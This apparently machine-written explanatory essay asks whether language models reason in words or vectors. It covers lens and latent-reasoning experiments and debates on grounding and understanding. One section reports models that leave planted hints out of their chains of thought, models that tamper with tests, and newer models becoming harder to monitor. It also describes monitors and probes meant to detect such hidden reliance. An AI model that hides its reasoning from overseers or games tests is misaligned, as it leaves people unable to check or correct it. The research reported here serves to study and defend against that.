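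To test what the model could do with much less of the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that the test would target its reasoning and not its output. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero at the strongest setting. The model became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and recalling trivia. But it could still judge the sentiment of a text, recognize ungrammatical sentences, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice exams. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, a practice the next section examines.

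These results are strong evidence against the claim that all silent processing uses words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the task requires, and bypasses it for well-practised routines. This fits most of their examples, but they can't yet predict whether a new task will use the J-space. Trivia is an awkward case because recalling a single fact might seem routine.

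### Nearly discrete states

The previous section suggested that a network might correct blurred vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues found something similar. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They measured this without the lens, so the lens can't have produced the effect.

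Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, point to another sign of discreteness. At a given position, a few words score very high in the lens while most score low. They would expect this of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they have proposed that human thought uses such a code. The similarity to human thought is only a parallel so far, but both observations suggest that the middle layers treat some concepts more like symbols than one would expect from their continuous numbers.

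### Words or concepts?

A word in the lens doesn't always mean the model has singled out that word. After Sonnet 4.5 read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When an 80-word list came from one category, nearly all its words appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were visible at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. The 25 active directions are therefore not 25 separate thoughts. Many of them together may represent one idea, such as "animals", which the lens can show only as a list of examples.

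Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that a model's concepts may not match its tokens one to one. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can be separate tokens, but a model may well have a single concept for all of them. It may also have a concept for "sheepdog" that matches no single token, and different representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. A ranked list of words can't show that last difference, which is a matter of binding, but experiments by McCoy and colleagues suggest that activations can encode it.

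The model's weights also give some evidence that the lens is only approximately right. MLP layers amplify the J-lens directions far more than random ones, up to about ten times as much. But in the early part of the readable range, they amplify certain features found by another method even more. These features are close to the word directions but not identical to them, so they may be nearer to what the model uses.

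The lens's findings depend on which ideas have their own token. Nanda and his collaborators noticed this in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes short Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," the lens showed 什么意思, roughly "what does it mean". Qwen normally recognized the pun, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from this phrase and three related ones, it replied with advice on nutrition. The result is preliminary, and simply removing the directions for these phrases had little effect. Still, an English-language model might represent the same idea without having a single token that would let the lens detect it.

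The lens returns mostly noise in the first third of the layers, which raises a similar problem. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain something it could, but in a form that one averaged grid can't translate. The lens also can't rule out non-verbal content in the middle layers, since its output is always words. The swap experiments limit how much this content can matter in the tasks they cover, but no one has run a comparable test on a task such as a spatial problem that is hard to describe in words.

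"Thinking in words" therefore fairly describes only part of what the model does. Even for that part, the evidence suggests only that the model uses concepts aligned with words, not that it forms sentences internally.

### Why words at all?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this alignment arises because a language model can act only by producing tokens. Whatever it works out must eventually affect its choice of words, so a format that already matches the vocabulary needs little translation. Nanda adds that many parts of the network must use the same direction for a concept in order to share it. Almost any direction would work, but training reinforces the one that leads to the corresponding word, and over many examples this could become the shared one.

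A language model's silent content may be verbal because the model outputs words or because it mostly reads text. If the output format is responsible, a model that also generates images should develop some visual silent content. If the reading is responsible, training on images as input should matter too. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing models that only read images with models that also generate them, though they would need a lens built from images as well as words.

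## Should a system reason in readable text or in vectors?

Many language models now work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In latent reasoning, a model also takes several steps, but it passes the intermediate results forward as vectors instead of writing them out. Developers may prefer vectors because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, each of which takes computing time, but vectors leave people without a record they can read.

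### Why writing out steps adds computation

A model with 32 layers sends every token through all 32, however hard the question is. During that pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. The tenth layer can use what the ninth computed, at the same position or an earlier one, but nothing from the twentieth. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model can't finish it in one pass.

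Writing a token gets around this limit because the token carries a result from one pass into the input of the next, where all 32 layers can work on it. Ten written tokens allow a chain of operations up to 320 layers long. Claude 3.5 Haiku can get from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one pass, but a question with ten such steps might not fit. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" can start its next lookup from the word "Texas".

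Writing out reasoning steps helps even small models a lot. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B (about one billion parameters) on school maths problems. The version that wrote out its steps got 59.4% right, compared with 30.1% for the version that answered at once.

### How much a token and a vector can carry

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has a nominal 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, roughly 3,700 times as many. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give the general limits, which we can write as

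```
N written tokens:   at most  N × log₂ V   bits
K latent vectors:   at most  K × d × B    bits
```

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, *d* the number of entries in a vector and *B* the number of reliable bits in each entry.

Real reasoning stays well below both limits. A token conveys 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 tokens are equally likely. If only two tokens could come next and they are equally likely, the next token conveys one bit. After "The capital of Texas is", the next token conveys almost no information because it is so predictable.

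The upper limit for vectors is even further above what they hold in practice. Some of the 16 bits in each entry are noise, the entries are correlated, and some of the information may be irrelevant to the problem. In the earlier superposition example, a vector of 4,096 entries could hold 50 active features with few errors. If each feature is either on or off, specifying which 50 out of a million are active takes about 780 bits, a little over 1% of the vector's nominal capacity.

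The comparison also overstates how narrow a bottleneck text is. After a model writes a token, attention at later positions can still reach the vectors behind it. The token is a bottleneck only for information going from the top layers back to the bottom ones, which has no other route.

### How latent reasoning works

Coconut, a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training large language models to reason in a continuous latent space*, sends the vector itself back to the bottom layer. A Coconut model answers a question as follows:

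1. It reads the question and a marker that opens the latent reasoning.
2. It computes the final-layer vector at the last position. An ordinary model would turn this vector into a token, but Coconut uses it directly as the next input.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six in most of the experiments below.
4. A second marker switches it back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

A Coconut model first learns to write out its reasoning steps. Its trainers then replace the written steps with vectors one at a time, training the model further after each replacement, until no written steps remain. CODI, a related method, trains one network to solve the same problems in text and in vectors. It also trains the network to make its activations just before the answer match in the two cases.

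Both methods therefore need written solutions to learn from. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 without them, using only questions and final answers. The model with latent steps did no better than one that answered immediately. The training signal from the answer mostly reached the first latent step and faded before the later ones, so those never learned to help produce the answer.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, add computation before each token instead. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up test-time compute with latent reasoning*. Two layers turn the input into vectors. A block of four layers processes these vectors, then runs again on its own output together with the same vectors. Two more layers turn the result into a token. If the block runs 32 times, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers,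 although the model stores weights for only eight. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, but it may need a shorter one.

### What it gains and loses

Vectors might also let a model search several options at once. A written token commits the model to one option, such as "Texas", while a vector could be a mix of "Texas" and "Oklahoma" until later steps rule one out. The Coconut paper reports signs of this parallel search on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must follow chains of statements like "every cat is a mammal" and avoid many dead ends.

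Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared the methods on both tasks:

| Method | Maths, GPT-2 | Maths, Llama 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.8% | 30.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 99.0% |

The latent models produced much shorter reasoning, using 9 to 13 tokens and vectors per maths problem, compared with about 30 tokens for written solutions. CODI performed nearly as well as written reasoning on maths, and both latent methods outperformed written reasoning on the puzzles.

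But the success on the puzzles doesn't seem to come from the latent steps. When the researchers shortened or removed these steps, the models almost always gave the same answer. The researchers also trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent steps, so that all three methods had the same training. On the logic tasks, answering immediately scored within half a percentage point of latent reasoning. On maths, written steps beat latent ones by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

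Results for recurrent depth are similar so far. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the model by Geiping and colleagues on arithmetic and found that extra repetitions helped only a little, far less than writing out the steps. All these models are small by current standards, and a large model trained this way from the start might make better use of its vectors.

### Agents with a private code

The choice between readable and unreadable formats also comes up when systems work together. Some already pass each other internal states instead of text, which gives them more bandwidth. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, however, that a third party can no longer read the exchange.

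In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a human-readable code makes agents less efficient. Two small neural networks moved around a five-by-five grid and had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each could see its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. At every step, each sent its partner one of four symbols. In one condition, the agents learned what to send. In the other, a fixed rule chose the symbol based on the treasure's direction from the sender.

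Agents with their own code needed 28.7 steps on average, while agents with the fixed, readable code needed 43.2, about 50% more. Zhang concludes that the agents' native processing doesn't have a language-like format and that the readable code slowed them down by requiring translation. If so, that would count against Fodor's claim that thought needs a language of thought.

The experiment is a poor test of that claim. The agents didn't need to communicate, because each could walk to the treasure and wait. From a corner, that takes at most eight moves, so neither group had learned the task well. Zhang also trained the two groups separately and stopped after 500 rounds, so the difference may show which code was easier to learn alongside the task. It doesn't show what happens when agents that think in one format have to speak in another. Both codes consisted of four discrete symbols, which the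 agents couldn't combine into anything like a sentence. One supporting measurement also can't be right as described. The private code supposedly carried 2.6 bits per symbol, but a four-symbol code can carry at most two bits per symbol.

Experiments with language models support the narrower conclusion that invented codes can work better than natural language when messages must be short. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one GPT agent described a flag and another had to pick it out. With descriptions of about ten characters, the second agent chose correctly 89% of the time when the agents used a code they had invented for efficiency, and 79% of the time when they used natural language. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave teams of agents a tight message budget. Most teams failed because they used abbreviated English and ran out of budget.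 The teams that succeeded used invented codes.

So a code made for one task can work better than English when messages have to be very short, as telegraph companies knew. This disadvantage of readable messages should shrink when the agents have room for full sentences. It concerns how agents communicate, so we can learn little from it about the format in which they reason.

### Does the text match the reasoning?

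A chain of thought is useful for oversight only if it at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer. The degree to which it does is called faithfulness, and it can be low even on easy problems. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but it had actually used two parallel paths.

Researchers often test faithfulness with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that.

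In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rates were lower, at 20% and 29%, for hints that a model ought to report, such as information obtained through unauthorized access. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

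These figures show that a chain of thought can't be treated as a full account of a model's reasons. But using a hint takes so little reasoning that the model can easily do it without writing anything down. The test doesn't show how much a model could hide if it had to plan something complicated.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that on hard enough tasks, a model has to use its text as working memory, for the reason given at the start of this section. A harmful plan with many steps would then have to pass through the text, where a person or another model could notice it. Models also tend to write down their intentions even when they don't need to.

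Monitorability is what matters for this purpose. It is how well someone can detect a property of the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. A chain of thought can be unfaithful in many details and still reveal that the model intends to cheat on a test.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct results could let the text drift away from ordinary language. Training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to leave things out. Latent reasoning could make the text unnecessary. They recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

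Guan and colleagues at OpenAI later built a set of tests for this. Some change a model's input and check whether a monitor can tell from the text that the change made a difference. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can find the route the model took. A third kind uses tasks whose result reveals what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible but its tests pass, the model must have tampered with them. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI also found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation.

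Later measurements support the description "fragile". OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, and Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the decrease "substantial". Much of the evidence comes from adversarial tests, and OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's documentation for a successor, which reports a further decline in monitorability on some tests.

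The reasons are partly in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Astra reportedly uses looped transformers. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself. TVN24, a Polish broadcaster, reports that OpenAI denies that a new method made Astra's reasoning less transparent, but accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and says it didn't intend this. Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study that attributes the loss of transparency since GPT-5 to growing ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. If that is right, models' reasoning can become less readable without anyone choosing to make it so.

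OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This follows the first recommendation by Korbak and colleagues, but measuring monitorability does not keep it from declining.

### Can people read latent reasoning?

Losing the text would matter less if people could recover the steps from the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this on problems such as how long Carmen needs to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. A written solution would have three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70.

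The researchers converted each latent vector into its ten most likely tokens, as if the model were about to write one of them. In a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order. The researchers then searched for complete solutions like this across all the problems, working backwards from the answer. When they also allowed numbers from the question, they found a solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method rarely finds a solution by chance.

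This search requires a known solution. When they had none, the researchers guessed which calculation a vector might hold and tested the guess by editing the question. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the vector that showed 30 should show 60. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, they found a solution this way for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. With the same training, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower in the larger Llama model. CODI models didn't show this drop, so larger models can be less readable but aren't always.

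The results may depend heavily on how the models were trained. Coconut and CODI both train on written solutions, which makes their vectors more likely to follow the same steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the method could fail on a model that learned latent reasoning with less help from text.

### Do the decoded steps produce the answer?

A vector can contain "30" even if the model never uses that number. The edits to Carmen's question show that the vector depends on the question, but not whether the model uses the vector to produce its answer.

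*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same patterns in models that shouldn't have them. One was trained like Coconut, but with fixed filler tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back to itself. It showed the same signs of parallel search on ProsQA, and its intermediate results on maths were even easier to decode overall than CODI's. So feeding vectors back can't be what causes these patterns.

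The researchers also removed the latent steps altogether:

| GPT-2 model | Maths, with steps | Maths, without | ProsQA, with steps | ProsQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Filler tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

Coconut and CODI clearly rely on their latent steps for maths but not for ProsQA, so the supposed search in their vectors doesn't explain their answers there. The last model did better at maths without latent steps, perhaps because its mixed training had also taught it to solve problems in text.

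Chang, Bai and colleagues are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026). They found that a simple linear map could largely recover the activations of written reasoning steps from latent vectors, and they describe the vectors as faithful, compressed encodings of those steps. Small edits to an early vector, meant to steer the models toward the correct answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of their answers.

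Their other interventions are less encouraging. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing a problem's latent vectors with those from another problem changed the answer 2.5% of the time, while the same swap with written reasoning changed it 95.0% of the time. Chang and colleagues stress that the latent swap more often shifted the probabilities towards the other problem's answer. Still, an encoding that the model can mostly do without is a weak guide to why it answered as it did.

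Written reasoning needs the same scrutiny, as the hint experiments show. But with text, a researcher can start from a step whose meaning is plain and test whether it matters, while with vectors they also have to work out what the step means.

### Monitoring text and vectors

Someone who only wants a warning of bad behaviour may not need to decode every step. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared how well monitors could detect when versions of Llama 3.2 1B relied on a planted hint. One version answered at once, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in vectors. Of those two, one used CODI and the other used SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into a written step.

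Each hint gave the correct answer in a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020". The researchers counted a model as relying on the hint if it answered correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. The monitor saw only the case with the hint. Because the models didn't use hints consistently, the researchers first trained them to do so.

On maths problems, the written steps often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. For example, its working might end at 80 while its answer was 60, as the user had suggested. Such mismatches occurred in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On everyday multiple-choice questions, the two rates were closer, at 26% and 7%, because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option.

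The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations at the answer. These were usually the best monitors, whether the model had reasoned in text, in vectors or not at all. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to a model's internals matter more than the format of its reasoning.

That conclusion is less secure on unfamiliar questions. The table below shows how well the monitors did on new datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every case of reliance ranks above every case without it.

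| Reasoning | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Everyday questions, text monitor | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

For the latent models, the text monitor read tokens that the researchers had converted from the vectors. The probe's score was lower on everyday questions than on familiar data, by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, but by only 0.05 for written reasoning. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help on those questions, because it turned every vector into much the same phrase about "people".

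The test may also make monitoring look easier than it is. By definition, a model that relies on a correct hint would have got the question wrong without it. A monitor could therefore do well just by spotting hard questions, which might explain why it scored 0.87 on a model that showed no reasoning.

Text also lets people look for misbehaviour they have no examples of yet, which is hard to do with a probe. All the monitors in the table were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they detect, but an ordinary language model given only instructions also scored 0.87 on the new maths problems by reading the written steps. Tools that translate activations into sentences might narrow this gap, if people can trust the translation.

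Text is therefore the better choice at present for systems whose reasoning someone may need to check. The latent models in these studies save computation but rarely give better answers, and the only drawback of reasoning in text is that it uses more tokens. If latent models became clearly more capable, developers would have a strong incentive to accept reasoning they can't read.

### Vectors made from words

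DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, uses both text and vectors. It starts with a sequence of random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times, until they form a text. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. This vector is an average of all the token vectors in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position. If it assigns 70% to "Texas" and 30% to "Oklahoma", the vector is 0.7 times the "Texas" vector plus 0.3 times the "Oklahoma" vector.

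*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, a similar model that writes one token after another. It uses opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a state people can read. DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016 (28.6 times Gemma 4's) if the states between revisions are unreadable, but 23,571 (1.1 times Gemma 4's) if they are readable. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.

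To find out which figure applies, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or those with a probability above 3%, left the model's scores on maths, science and programming tests intact. So the model needs far less than the nominal width of its vectors. With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, even after the first revision. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues. But it writes long answers as a series of canvases, so much of its reasoning in those tests still passed through finished text.

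A process can be hard to follow even when each state is readable. When the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning, the model first wrote 9, then changed it to 8 after filling in the reasoning. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". That digit appeared in the saved revisions but not in the finished text.

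Engels and colleagues attribute much of this readability to the way DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token vectors. Coconut feeds back its last layer's output without this constraint. They warn that even in DiffusionGemma, heavy training on results alone could make the vectors harder to read. A developer would therefore need to repeat the tests after each round of training.

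## Does the format decide whether a system understands?

A system could write out every step of its reasoning in plain English and still not understand any of it. The best-known arguments for this come from the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Both wrote about programs that manipulate symbols, decades before today's language models, so we need to ask whether their arguments apply to vectors.

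### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man finds the characters in the book, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle's argument runs as follows:

1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
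2. The man runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running a program isn't enough.

Many critics reject the first premise, arguing that the man is only part of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle replied that the man could memorize the book and still understand nothing. Critics answer that the memorized program might then support a second mind, whose understanding the man doesn't share. Others would put the program in a robot with cameras, but Searle objected that the camera signals would reach the man as more meaningless characters.

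Changing the format doesn't affect this argument. If we gave the man a language model's weights and enough time, he could do all the multiplications by hand. He might arrive at (1, 0), as in the toy grid, with no idea that it stands for Texas. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that Searle aimed his criticism at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. If Searle is right, neither format is enough for understanding. The reply about the whole system works equally well for both formats.

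### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad asked a narrower question in 1990. He wanted to know how a program's symbols could mean anything by themselves, apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. His argument has these steps:

1. A symbolic program handles symbols only by their shape.
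2. Its rules and definitions link each symbol only to other symbols.
3. Following such links never leads to the things the symbols stand for.
4. So any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who interpret them.

The Dallas program has this difficulty. Whether a programmer calls the state `texas` or `s17`, every fact about it leads only to another name.

Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to the senses and define the rest in terms of them. A system that can recognize horses and stripes could learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes. He thought neural networks were well suited to recognizing such categories, and symbols to combining them into new ones.

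### Do vectors have the same problem?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text faces a vector grounding problem. Its vectors are less arbitrary than `s17` because training places words used in similar contexts close together, but this closeness is still a relation between vectors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very intelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and answers in their place, though it has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller expected it to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that the octopus never fails and ask only whether its messages would mean anything.

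The answer depends on what "grounding" means. They distinguish five uses of the word:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and movements in the same system | "Football" and the feeling of kicking |
| Relational | Other representations | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
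| Communicative | Another speaker's use of it | Checking that both speakers mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | A store of knowledge | A question to MYCIN and its rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider referential grounding the essential kind of grounding, because the other kinds connect representations only to more representations. Relations among representations can't alone determine what a system's states are about. The geography of a fantasy novel can be perfectly consistent without describing any real place, so something besides consistency has to connect a map to our world.

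They think Harnad's solution has the same gap. To show this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But it would have only recordings, just as a language model has only text. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but this is a difference of degree.

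### What connects a model to the world

According to the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière use, a state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and the system must have the state because carrying this information was useful. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because it fails the second condition. Certain neurons in the visual system meet both, since they respond to edges and evolution preserved them because they do. The second condition also makes error possible, because it gives a state a function, which smoke lacks. A neuron whose function is to detect edges is in error when it fires and there is no edge.

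A language model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text, just as most of us can think about enriched uranium without having been near it because others have told us about it. Fine-tuning can meet the second condition, because human raters rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and training keeps internal states that help the model give true answers. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the two philosophers add that predicting text may be enough by itself in narrow domains such as board games.

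Several replies emphasize that models depend on people. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a model learns from text that people's contact with the world has already structured, so it gets around the grounding problem without solving it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, points out that the theory's credibility comes from its application to animals, which evolution selected for succeeding at tasks like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing suitable language, and their link to the world comes from the raters.

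Depending on other people doesn't seem enough to rule out reference, since we also depend on them when we refer to uranium. But a person who learns about uranium from others has handled plenty of other things, while a text-only model depends on other people for everything. The appeal to raters also has a weakness, because they reward what they believe, so a mistake they all share would earn the same reward as a fact. This objection is weaker when training uses an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

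Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what we gain from referential grounding. An example from Wojciech Kryszak's comment on the philosophers' post sharpens the question. Engineers tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If this counts as grounding, a heating system could have it. Grounding would then help to settle what a state is about, but understanding would require much more.

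*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) connects the relational and referential kinds. People leave patterns in language when they use words to refer to things, and training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the world's structure survives this process.

### Maps, colours and dates

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several early results. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' vectors better than chance, and more accurately with larger models. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of text characters with positions labelled "left" or "north". The model could apply these words to new grids, even after the researchers had rotated the directions. Given some examples, it also did well at producing the red, green and blue values of new colour names.

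In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran names of places through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. Other probes predicted dates, such as the year a historical figure died or a film came out. The probes worked well on names they hadn't been trained on, and more flexible probes did little better. So latitude, longitude and date correspond roughly to directions in activation space.

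A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Suppose an activation is (4, 1, 7), where the last entry is a city's longitude. If the rest of the network multiplies the entries by 1, −1 and 0 and adds them up, it gets 3. Changing the longitude to 70 would still give 3, because that entry is multiplied by 0. A probe could recover the longitude exactly, even though the longitude has no effect on what the model writes.

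*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that structured activations don't establish understanding, partly because two networks can arrange their vectors in similar ways while responding to different properties of the input. To find out whether a model uses a map in its activations, researchers have to change the map and see whether the model's answers change to match.

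### The Othello board

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this for the board game Othello in a 2022 study. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

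The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, and more flexible ones less than 2%. The flexible probes might have been computing part of the board state themselves, so the researchers also edited the activations until, for instance, the probe classified a particular black disc as white, and then let the model continue. Its predicted moves largely fitted the edited board. This worked even for positions that can't occur in a legal game, so the model can't simply have been recalling similar games.

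Neel Nanda and colleagues later found out why the linear probes had done badly. The model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" were highly accurate, and the researchers could change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations.

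The board was easy to read only after someone had guessed the right terms, which a person could do in this case. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that some of a language model's representations are partly or wholly "alien" because its training differs so much from human experience. A model might track something useful for prediction that matches no human concept, and then no list of human concepts would include the right term.

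### Good predictions from a bad map

Othello may be a favourable case, because its legal moves depend on the whole board. In other domains, a model can predict well without representing much of the situation. In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full, so a model that picked columns at random would nearly always pick a legal move.

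Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this example in 2024 to argue for stricter tests. A model with a coherent picture should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after two that lead to different situations. A model can fail either test even when nearly all its next moves are legal.

The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The models gave valid directions nearly all the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from them contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Vafa reported that closing 1% of the streets reduced one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Models trained on random routes had better maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes cover situations that a good driver avoids.

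In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on each planet. If the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, these predictions should have followed it. Instead, they fitted a meaningless formula that changed with the set of solar systems the researchers used.

This shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a system has found the law behind them. The same applies to the street map, which only had to be right along the usual routes. The orbit model may still have learned something general about orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately without knowing the law of gravity, and predicting positions may never require a model to represent force.

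### Predicting states instead of words

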